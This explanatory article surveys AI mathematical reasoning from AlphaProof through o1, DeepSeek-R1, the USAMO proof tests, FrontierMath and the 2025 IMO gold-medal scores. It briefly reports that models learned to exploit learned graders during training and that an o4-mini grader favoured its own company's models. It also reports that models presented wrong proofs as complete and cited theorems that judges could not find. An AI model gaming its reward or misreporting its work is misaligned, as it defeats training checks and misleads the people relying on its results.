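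When the search finds a proof, the standard Lean program checks the complete file again. A further check confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

### Training on 80 million problems

After its initial training on code, mathematical text and Mathlib proofs, the network needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a process called autoformalization. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many translations of each problem.

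The translator's training data began with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand. The team then had it translate problems for which a correct Lean version already existed, and used a small-scale version of AlphaProof to try to prove the two versions equivalent. Translations proved equivalent were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

Before the 2024 Olympiad, a panel of Lean experts judged the translator's first answer correct on 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems, including 81% of those in algebra and 33% in combinatorics. A wrong translation is still useful for training because it is a precise statement that can usually be proved or disproved, and Lean can check either result. AlphaProof was randomly told to prove or disprove each statement, so it could learn even from a mistranslation that made a theorem false.

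A program called the matchmaker chose which problems AlphaProof attempted. It favoured new problems and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it rarely returned to problems AlphaProof solved every time. It gave larger search budgets to problems AlphaProof had failed to solve. The system trained on successful proofs and disproofs and discarded failed attempts. One training example in ten still came from Mathlib.

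This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. Producing the translations had taken about another 100,000 TPU-days. The training made later searches more efficient. The final network could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 rounds of search, while early versions could not reach that level with vastly more.

### Training again on a single problem

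If a long search still fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can resume training with a focus on that problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. It resembles George Pólya's advice in *How to Solve It*, a classic book on solving mathematical problems, to look for an easier related problem.

Gemini first writes variants of the target problem in Lean, including special cases, simpler versions, generalizations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. Another program makes small systematic changes to the assumptions and goals. The most promising variants then become starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands of variants.

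A copy of AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem. Each success adjusts its network, so it gradually specializes in that problem. It stops when it proves the original. The method assumes that AlphaProof can solve some of the variants and that solving them helps with the original problem.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The team stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the IMO released its problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, agreed to judge the solutions under IMO marking rules. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

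| Problem | Subject | Result | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| P2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| P3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | | 0 |
| P4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| P5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | | 0 |
| P6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

Four of the problems, P1, P2, P5 and P6, asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. The experts left the answer blank in Lean, and Gemini generated 500 candidates for each problem, which always included the correct answer. AlphaProof then spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for P1 and 98% for P2, but only 7% for P6, the hardest problem.

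P4 required a proof that two angles in a complicated diagram add up to 180 degrees. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, people would usually approach it with trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, chosen to form a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, and the engine could finish the proof by comparing their angles and sides.

P2 asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* eventually stops changing as *n* increases. The only such pair, (1, 1), is easy to guess, but the proof is difficult until one notices that *ab* + 1 is useful, and fairly direct after that. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a problem-by-problem analysis on a mathematics and AI blog, says AlphaProof found this idea and used it much as the neatest official solution does.

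P6 was AlphaProof's most impressive result, because only five of the 609 contestants solved it completely. The problem concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. Human solutions build up general facts about such functions, but AlphaProof applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. Lemmata found this disappointing and argued that such a proof gives mathematicians little idea of why the result is true. That is a fair criticism of the proof's value to readers, but the proof is still correct.

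The two failures were both in combinatorics. In P5, the task is to find how many attempts a snail needs to guarantee that it can cross a grid containing hidden monsters. Solving it requires little mathematical knowledge, but a formal version has to define a strategy, what the snail learns from each attempt and what it means for a strategy to always succeed. The experts failed to produce a Lean version on the first day. P3 concerns a sequence where each new number counts how often the previous one has already appeared. According to Lemmata, the team let AlphaProof run for an extra day on P3 because it seemed close to an intermediate result worth one point. AlphaProof never reached that result, which would have brought the total to 29, the threshold for gold.

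The mix of subjects clearly affected the score. That year's exam had two combinatorics problems and only one in geometry, AlphaGeometry 2's speciality. The same systems might well have reached a gold-medal score on an exam with two geometry problems and one in combinatorics.

### Results on past problems

The full paper, published in November 2025, reports tests of AlphaProof on many more problems. The table shows the percentage it solved with different amounts of computation per problem. The IMO set contains 258 past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990. The first two rows show results with tree search alone, and the last two show results with test-time reinforcement learning added.

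| Average computation per problem | miniF2F (corrected) | Putnam | IMO, all | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 27.9 | 33.2 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 39.4 | 43.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 45.5 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
| 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 |

AlphaProof scored 96% on miniF2F even with only two minutes on one chip, which left the benchmark little room to measure further improvement. These figures probably overstate what the July 2024 version could do, because the paper describes the Olympiad team's method only as "similar". Other provers also improved in the meantime, with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reaching 88.9% on miniF2F in 2025.

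To reduce the risk of memorised solutions, the team excluded all Lean code from the first stage of training and removed close matches to the test problems from the later stages. But they acknowledge that the general web text may have contained discussions of the problems, or solutions to them, in ordinary language. The 2024 Olympiad is better evidence of whether the system relied on memorised solutions, although six problems are a very small sample.

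Increasing computation 360,000-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days, raised the IMO score by 25 percentage points, or only about 1.4 points per doubling. Test-time reinforcement learning accounted for about the last 15 points, so extra training on a single problem could succeed after tree search had stopped making progress.

The contribution of the tree search itself is less certain. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, one participant quoted Stanislas Polu, a researcher behind GPT-f, as saying he had never been convinced that tree search worked better than sampling proofs and retraining on the successful ones. Another participant, Jason Rute, replied that earlier experiments with HyperTree Proof Search had shown faster learning with the tree-based method. Every row in the table includes tree search, so the scores don't show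 how much it contributed.

AlphaProof remained weak at combinatorics however much computation it used. With the most computation, it solved about 73% of the algebra problems but only 20% of the combinatorics problems. This may be partly because combinatorics problems are hard to express in Lean, which would have reduced the quality of the training data. The translator's 33% success rate in combinatorics supports this explanation. However, experts wrote the test problems by hand, so bad translations of the test cannot explain the gap.

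This matters for the compression argument because neither algebra nor combinatorics needs laboratory experiments. If that were enough for fast progress, the two should have advanced together. The large difference between them suggests that progress in 2024 also depended on how easily people could turn a subject into problems a computer could check.

### Objections to the silver-medal claim

People did some of the work by translating the problems into formal statements. Hubert and colleagues reply that the judges they consulted cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, and that IMO contestants may receive the exam in their own language. That comparison is a little generous, since translating from English to French doesn't require deciding how to define a strategy formally, as the problem about a snail did. Their better evidence is a side experiment in which the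 automatic translator correctly formalized P1, P2 and P6, the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve. Human translation therefore probably didn't change AlphaProof's score, but a fully automatic system would still have been unreliable on a typical exam.

The system found the answers itself, without the experts supplying them. Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked about this on the forum, and Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, confirmed it. Buzzard added that he would otherwise have harshly criticized the claim.

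Time is a more serious problem for the comparison with human medallists. AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved, several times longer than contestants have for the whole paper. Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more with three days per problem. In comments reported by Scientific American, Gowers agreed that they would undoubtedly have scored higher, but he thought the result was well beyond what automatic provers could do before and expected the times to fall. Hubert and colleagues concede that the computation far exceeded the contest's limits and defend the result on much the same grounds. "Silver-medal score" accurately describes the marks, but they were not earned under contest conditions.

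Elapsed days also understate the computation involved, because many chips work at once. A budget of 500 TPU-days per problem could mean 250 chips running for two days. Together, the translations and main training took about 180,000 TPU-days, or nearly 500 years on one chip. Hubert and colleagues accept that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. They describe the project as pathfinding work that others can make more efficient, and they promise an interactive tool for mathematicians to try the system.

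The proofs were hard to read. Floris van Doorn, another Lean user, noticed that the solution to P2 starts an induction on the number 12, with the whole substantive argument in the first case and a trivial second case. AlphaProof's search did little to discourage such steps, because it stops at the first proof it finds and the longest-branch rule doesn't penalize an unnecessary step on a shorter branch.

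Lean users disagreed about what the result meant for research. Buzzard called the IMO "child's play" compared with research mathematics, and pointed out that Lean could not yet express the interesting conjectures in Buzzard's area. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought useful applications were much closer. Mathematicians often want to know whether a small intermediate claim is true before building on it, and a reliable "yes" would help even if nobody could follow the proof. Both can be right, since Morrison's use still needs a mathematician to choose the claim and a library that can express it.

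Hubert and colleagues describe the remaining limits much as Buzzard does. AlphaProof works with a library of known concepts and does not add new ones, and they regard developing a sense of which questions are interesting as an open problem.

Google DeepMind also tried the 2024 problems with a version of Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language and did not need the problems translated into Lean. The company reported no score, saying only that the results "showed great promise". A year later, language models working this way reached gold-medal scores.

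## September 2024 to spring 2025: language models trained to reason

Less than two months after Google DeepMind announced its silver-medal score, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Models like o1 are now usually called reasoning models. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, largely on questions with known answers, so a simple program can check the model's answers.

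### What o1 gained from training and from longer thinking

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with an earlier model, GPT-4o, on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the questions, or fewer than two out of 15. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each question. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score to 83%, and letting a trained scoring program choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A score of 93% would place o1 among the top 500 students in the United States.

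Accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time per question. But OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. Making 64 times as many attempts raised the score by only nine percentage points. Voting helped GPT-4o even less, raising its score from 9% for single attempts to 13% for a vote among 64, according to an appendix to the announcement. Voting helps little when a model seldom finds the right answer, so the training had to come first.

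The same appendix shows how unevenly the gains fell across subjects. GPQA Diamond is a test of difficult science questions.

| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9% | 74% |
| GPQA physics | 60% | 93% |
| GPQA chemistry | 40% | 65% |
| GPQA biology | 62% | 69% |

Mathematics gained most and biology least, which is consistent with the compression argument. But none of these tests involves laboratory work, so the lack of experiments can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that physics questions depend more on long calculations, while biology questions depend more on knowing facts.

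### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI gave few details of o1's training and hid the model's raw working from users, partly for competitive reasons. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. They first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without giving it human solutions to imitate. The training repeated four steps:

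1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at a question, each with its working and a final answer in a fixed format.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward if they match. A second reward, with equal weight, checks that the attempt follows the format.
3. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
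4. Training adjusts the model to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The formula for the advantage of attempt *i*, which earns reward *r*ᵢ, is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures the rewards' spread around that average, is about 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the correct attempt and less strongly away from each wrong one.

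| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them. The useful questions are those the model solves some of the time, which is also why AlphaProof's matchmaker favoured them.

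DeepSeek calls this method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO needs no second network because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It also limits how far a single update can change the model, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million attempts.

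Guo and colleagues chose not to have another neural network grade the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training. Their simple rule is harder to exploit, but like AIME grading it checks only the final answer, so training also reinforces any mistakes in an attempt that reaches the right number.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a vote among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its answers grew longer without any instruction to write more, and they began to include checks, alternative approaches and interruptions with the word "wait". Late in training, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped.

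R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, the team added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training, including some on human preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly above R1-Zero, so nearly all the mathematical gain came from rewarding correct answers.

It is less clear how much reasoning the original model had already learned. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its training text contained a lot of mathematics and many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have mainly strengthened habits the model had picked up from that text. They think such models already have considerable potential, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation. They expect machines trained this way to surpass people at tasks with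 a reliable check, and they regard tasks without one as an open problem.

### Full proofs on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

OpenAI noted that o1's best AIME score was above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where contestants have to write proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems from the March 2025 USAMO within hours of their release, before solutions could enter the training data. Each model attempted every problem four times, with instructions to prove its result and include every important step.

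Each of the four judges had been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges independently marked each solution out of 7, giving partial credit for significant progress. The USAMO publishes no official marking scheme, so they wrote their own from solutions they had checked. The first round covered six models, and the judges did not know which model had written which proof. The team later added five more models, whose solutions were not fully anonymous.

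The table shows average scores and the totals that o3-mini, one of the models, gave when the team used it to mark the same solutions.

| Model | Round | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) | Total from o3-mini as marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Later | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | Later | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
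| o4-mini | Later | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | First | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | Later | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | First | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | First | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | First | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 19.5 |

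No model in the first round scored more than 2 points out of 42. Of the 168 attempts by the seven lowest-scoring models, only Grok 3's proof for problem 1 earned full marks. The original R1 scored slightly higher than o1-pro, although the test cost about $2 to run on R1 and $228 on o1-pro.

Problem 5 shows how much easier an answer can be than a proof. It asks which positive whole numbers *k* make this expression a whole number for every positive whole number *n*:

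(C(*n*, 0)ᵏ + C(*n*, 1)ᵏ + … + C(*n*, *n*)ᵏ) / (*n* + 1)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* objects from *n*. When *n* is 2, the expression becomes (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which equals 4/3 for *k* = 1, 2 for *k* = 2, 10/3 for *k* = 3 and 6 for *k* = 4. Someone could correctly guess from these values that the answer is all even numbers. The hard part is proving that every even *k* works for every *n*. The guess would earn full marks on a test like the AIME, but the USAMO judges wanted the proof, and no model averaged more than 0.3 out of 7.

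Guessing from small cases was one of the models' typical errors. The most common errors were faulty logic and unjustified steps, and o3-mini often called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. In one attempt, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then treated it as true for all indices. Models also tended to repeat the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. Most models were good at algebra and arithmetic, however, and all nine correct solutions to the geometry problem used long calculations without geometric insight.

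Some mistakes probably came from the training method. Models often put a final answer in a box, as they had to in training, even when the problem asked only for a proof. On problem 5, QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and boxed 2.

Students usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their proofs as complete. Two attempts by o3 were the notable exceptions. Wrong proofs are therefore time-consuming for a mathematician, who has to read them carefully to find the gap.

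Models were not reliable enough to replace human judges in grading proofs. Although o3-mini had the marking scheme and a correct solution to each problem, it gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while the judges gave them 0.9. Claude 3.7's grades were similarly inflated. The newer o4-mini came closer to the judges overall, but it favoured OpenAI's models and gave o1-pro 12.8 points, compared with the judges' 1.2. Using these graders to reward proofs in training would have rewarded many bad ones.

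Petrov and colleagues concluded that proof-writing at this level would require "substantial advances", but scores on the same paper improved within weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.5 out of 7 on problem 1, and DeepSeek's May update solved that problem on all four attempts. The May update, o3 and o4-mini were released after the problems became public, so their training data may have included solutions. Their scores are therefore weaker evidence than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available when the paper came out.

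The strongest models still scored almost nothing on the other four problems. But in May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved one that experts rate "medium-hard". According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), this was not very surprising, because older models had seemed close to solving it. In July 2025, models trained on whole proofs reached gold-medal scores at the IMO.

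### FrontierMath and the dispute over its funding

The AIME was also becoming too easy to separate the best models. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred new problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that more than 70 mathematicians helped create it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4, added later, as research-level mathematics.

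A typical FrontierMath problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI has published only 12 problems and keeps the rest private so that solutions don't spread online. Models can write and run Python code while they work. They submit each answer as a short program, which usually produces a number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit.

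FrontierMath tests much harder mathematics than the AIME but still does not grade the argument. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post written after o3-mini did well on the benchmark, objects that problems with short answers require different skills from proof contests or a mathematician's job. The USAMO results, in which o3-mini came last, support this objection.

Scientific American reported that the best of the first models Epoch AI tested solved less than 2% of the problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Because the problems were unpublished, such a large jump seemed to show that reasoning models could do far more than repeat familiar solutions.

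It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it. The institute admitted that it should have told them more. In a reply in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

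Critics had good reason to worry, because a verbal promise is weak protection and the held-back set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's report but would not vouch for it without an independent test.

o3 scored lower in Epoch AI's own tests than OpenAI had announced. In Epoch AI's September 2025 standings, as reported in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 led with 24.8% and o3 was fifth. GPT-5 was the first model to score about as well in Epoch AI's tests as OpenAI had announced for o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computation, or that the scores differed because OpenAI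 tested o3 on 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

A later comparison found no clear sign that access to the solutions helped. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results make cheating by GPT-5.4 Pro look unlikely, but they don't establish what happened with o3.

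### From 2% to 94%

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best FrontierMath score was 2.0% before o3, 24% after it and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd's (2026) review of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

| Date | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|
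| November 2024 | 2% | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | 24% (o3, from OpenAI's own test) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 41% | Epoch AI |
| First half of 2026 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3) | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | 94% | Todd |

In 2025, models compared well with strong students working under time pressure. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which eight teams of mathematics undergraduates and subject experts had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer problems than the eight teams solved between them.

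Repeated attempts helped on FrontierMath too, but with shrinking returns. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 29% of the Tier 1–3 problems with one attempt. With 32 attempts, it solved 46% at least once. The first doubling, from one attempt to two, added 5.4 percentage points, and the last, from 16 to 32, added only 1.5. Together, all the models Epoch AI had tested had solved 57%.

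Faulty problems probably explain part of that apparent limit. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI found errors of some kind in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version in June, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed. If a third of the old problems could not be graded correctly, a perfect solver would have scored only about 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was much closer to the maximum than it looked.

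Because of the corrections, scores from before and after June 2026 are not directly comparable, and some of the rise from 50% to 94% may come from better problems. But the corrections can't account for most of the rise since 2024, when the best model solved 2% of the problems. Scores have also risen on Tier 4, the hardest tier, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model.

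## July 2025: gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language

At the 2025 Olympiad in Queensland, Australia, two language models, an experimental one from OpenAI and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Each solved problems 1 to 5 completely and scored nothing on problem 6, for 35 points out of 42, exactly the minimum for gold. Five students scored all 42, according to the newspaper Dawn.

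### How the two companies got their scores

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists for each proof, hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and internet | None | None |
| Method, as far as the company described it | General reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, long thinking, parallel computation | Parallel thinking, reinforcement learning on proofs and multi-step problems, a collection of good solutions, general hints |
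| Announcement | 19 July | 21 July |

OpenAI has given only an outline of its method. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with researchers Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, covers the main ideas. DeepSeek had trained R1 by comparing its final answers with known ones, but that method can't mark a proof several pages long. The OpenAI team says its advance was reinforcement learning that works on such "hard-to-verify" tasks. It also let the model reason for much longer and ran more computation in parallel, partly by using several agents. Brown would not describe the exact techniques, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI scored the model's attempts during training.

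The three researchers formed the core team, and their final push took about two months. They chose prose over Lean because they wanted methods that would work in other subjects, and Wei thought informal reasoning applied to much more of the world than formalization did. The proofs were hard to read. Wei called their style "a little atrocious", and the team considered having ChatGPT rewrite them before deciding to publish the originals.

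OpenAI's model used a great deal of computation on problem 6 and then gave no answer. This was an improvement on the models tested on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in March, which almost always presented wrong proofs as complete.

Brown said that the time needed to test models could slow later progress. Wei estimated that a research problem might take a talented mathematician 1,500 hours, about a thousand times as long as an IMO problem. If a model also has to think for 1,500 hours, developers must wait about two months for test results, even if they run many tests in parallel.

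*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google's method in slightly more detail. Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. For the Olympiad, Google trained it further on proofs and other multi-step problems, using new reinforcement learning techniques. Google also gave it access to a selection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general advice on IMO problems to its instructions. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, it worked from the official problem statements without human translation.

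Both models kept to the students' time limit, but neither company said how much computation it had used.

### What the IMO certified

IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score of 35 points and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. The confirmation covered only the submitted answers. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

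Human involvement matters because a small hint can make a problem much easier. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, even mentioning the number 6 in the prompt for problem 4 would be cheating. Google described its hints as general, but the IMO did not check them.

OpenAI's score had no official backing. Joseph Myers had warned in June, on the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), that the IMO's marking schemes are not public, and that companies wanting a comparable score should arrange for official coordinators to mark their work. The lack of official marking matters less here than it might have, because marking schemes mostly settle how much credit an incomplete solution deserves, and all of OpenAI's points came from solutions that its three graders unanimously judged correct. The company also published the proofs so that others could check them.

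The timing of the companies' announcements caused an argument unrelated to whether the proofs were correct. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, but OpenAI published first. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, collected the two sides' statements. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the IMO board had asked all the laboratories to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Brown replied that a board member had asked OpenAI to wait only until after the award ceremony, and that OpenAI had done so. He added that OpenAI had declined the IMO's invitation to enter a Lean version of the contest, and that the IMO had never mentioned one in ordinary language.

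### Five manageable problems and one very hard one

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the gold medals provided little information about progress, because the exam had an unusual mix of problems. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from about 5 for the easiest IMO problems to 50 for those Chen calls "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Burnham's view of the AI solutions |
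|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Awkward, with a lot of algebra in place of one geometric insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind, as it is for people |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The same straightforward approach people take |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | The same straightforward approach people take |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The same straightforward approach people take |
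| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct answer |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 paper had five problems rated 25 or below and a sixth rated 50. Only one other paper since 2000 had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems were rated 50. The USA Mathematical Olympiad problem that Deep Think had solved by May was rated 30, so the 2025 IMO had no problems in the range that would have revealed a new ability. Solving the first five required no more than models had already done, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

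The language models scored seven points more than Google's 2024 systems, but because of the same gap, this exam can't show whether they had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40. All five problems that the language models solved were much easier than that, and the one they missed was much harder.

In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. A simple arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. Proving that no arrangement uses fewer is harder than finding one that uses 2,112. According to Willison, only 6 of the 630 contestants earned full marks, and another 55 earned partial credit.

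### Two of the solutions

Problem 1 was the easiest for people but surprisingly awkward for the models. It concerns a triangle of dots at the points (*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *a* + *b* is at most *n* + 1. Each side of the triangle has *n* dots, and *n* is at least 3. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to determine how many lines can be sunny when *n* different lines cover all the dots.

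The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever *n* is. The key step is to show that when *n* is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's outline contains 3*n* − 3 dots, and a line that doesn't run along a side can hit at most two of them. So *n* such lines would cover at most 2*n* dots, which is less than 3*n* − 3 when *n* is greater than 3. With *n* = 4, for example, they would cover at most eight of the nine.

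A side line is never sunny, so removing it and its dots leaves the same number of sunny lines in a triangle with one fewer dot per side and one fewer line. Repeating this reduces any arrangement to *n* = 3, which has only six dots to cover.

| Sunny lines | Three lines that cover all six dots |
|---|---|
| 0 | *x* = 1, *x* = 2, *x* = 3 |
| 1 | *x* = 1, *y* = 1, *y* = *x* |
| 3 | *y* = *x*, *x* + 2*y* = 5, 2*x* + *y* = 5 |

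Larger triangles allow the same numbers, because one can add side lines back.

The remaining case to rule out is two sunny lines. A sunny line covers at most two of the six dots, so the third line must cover at least two. If it covers three, it is a side line, and the other three dots form a small triangle in which every pair lies on a line parallel to a side. Each sunny line can then cover only one of those dots, so two sunny lines can't cover all three. If the third line covers exactly two dots, three of the remaining four lie along one side of the big triangle. One of the two sunny lines would have to pass through two of those three dots, but then it would be the side line, which isn't sunny.

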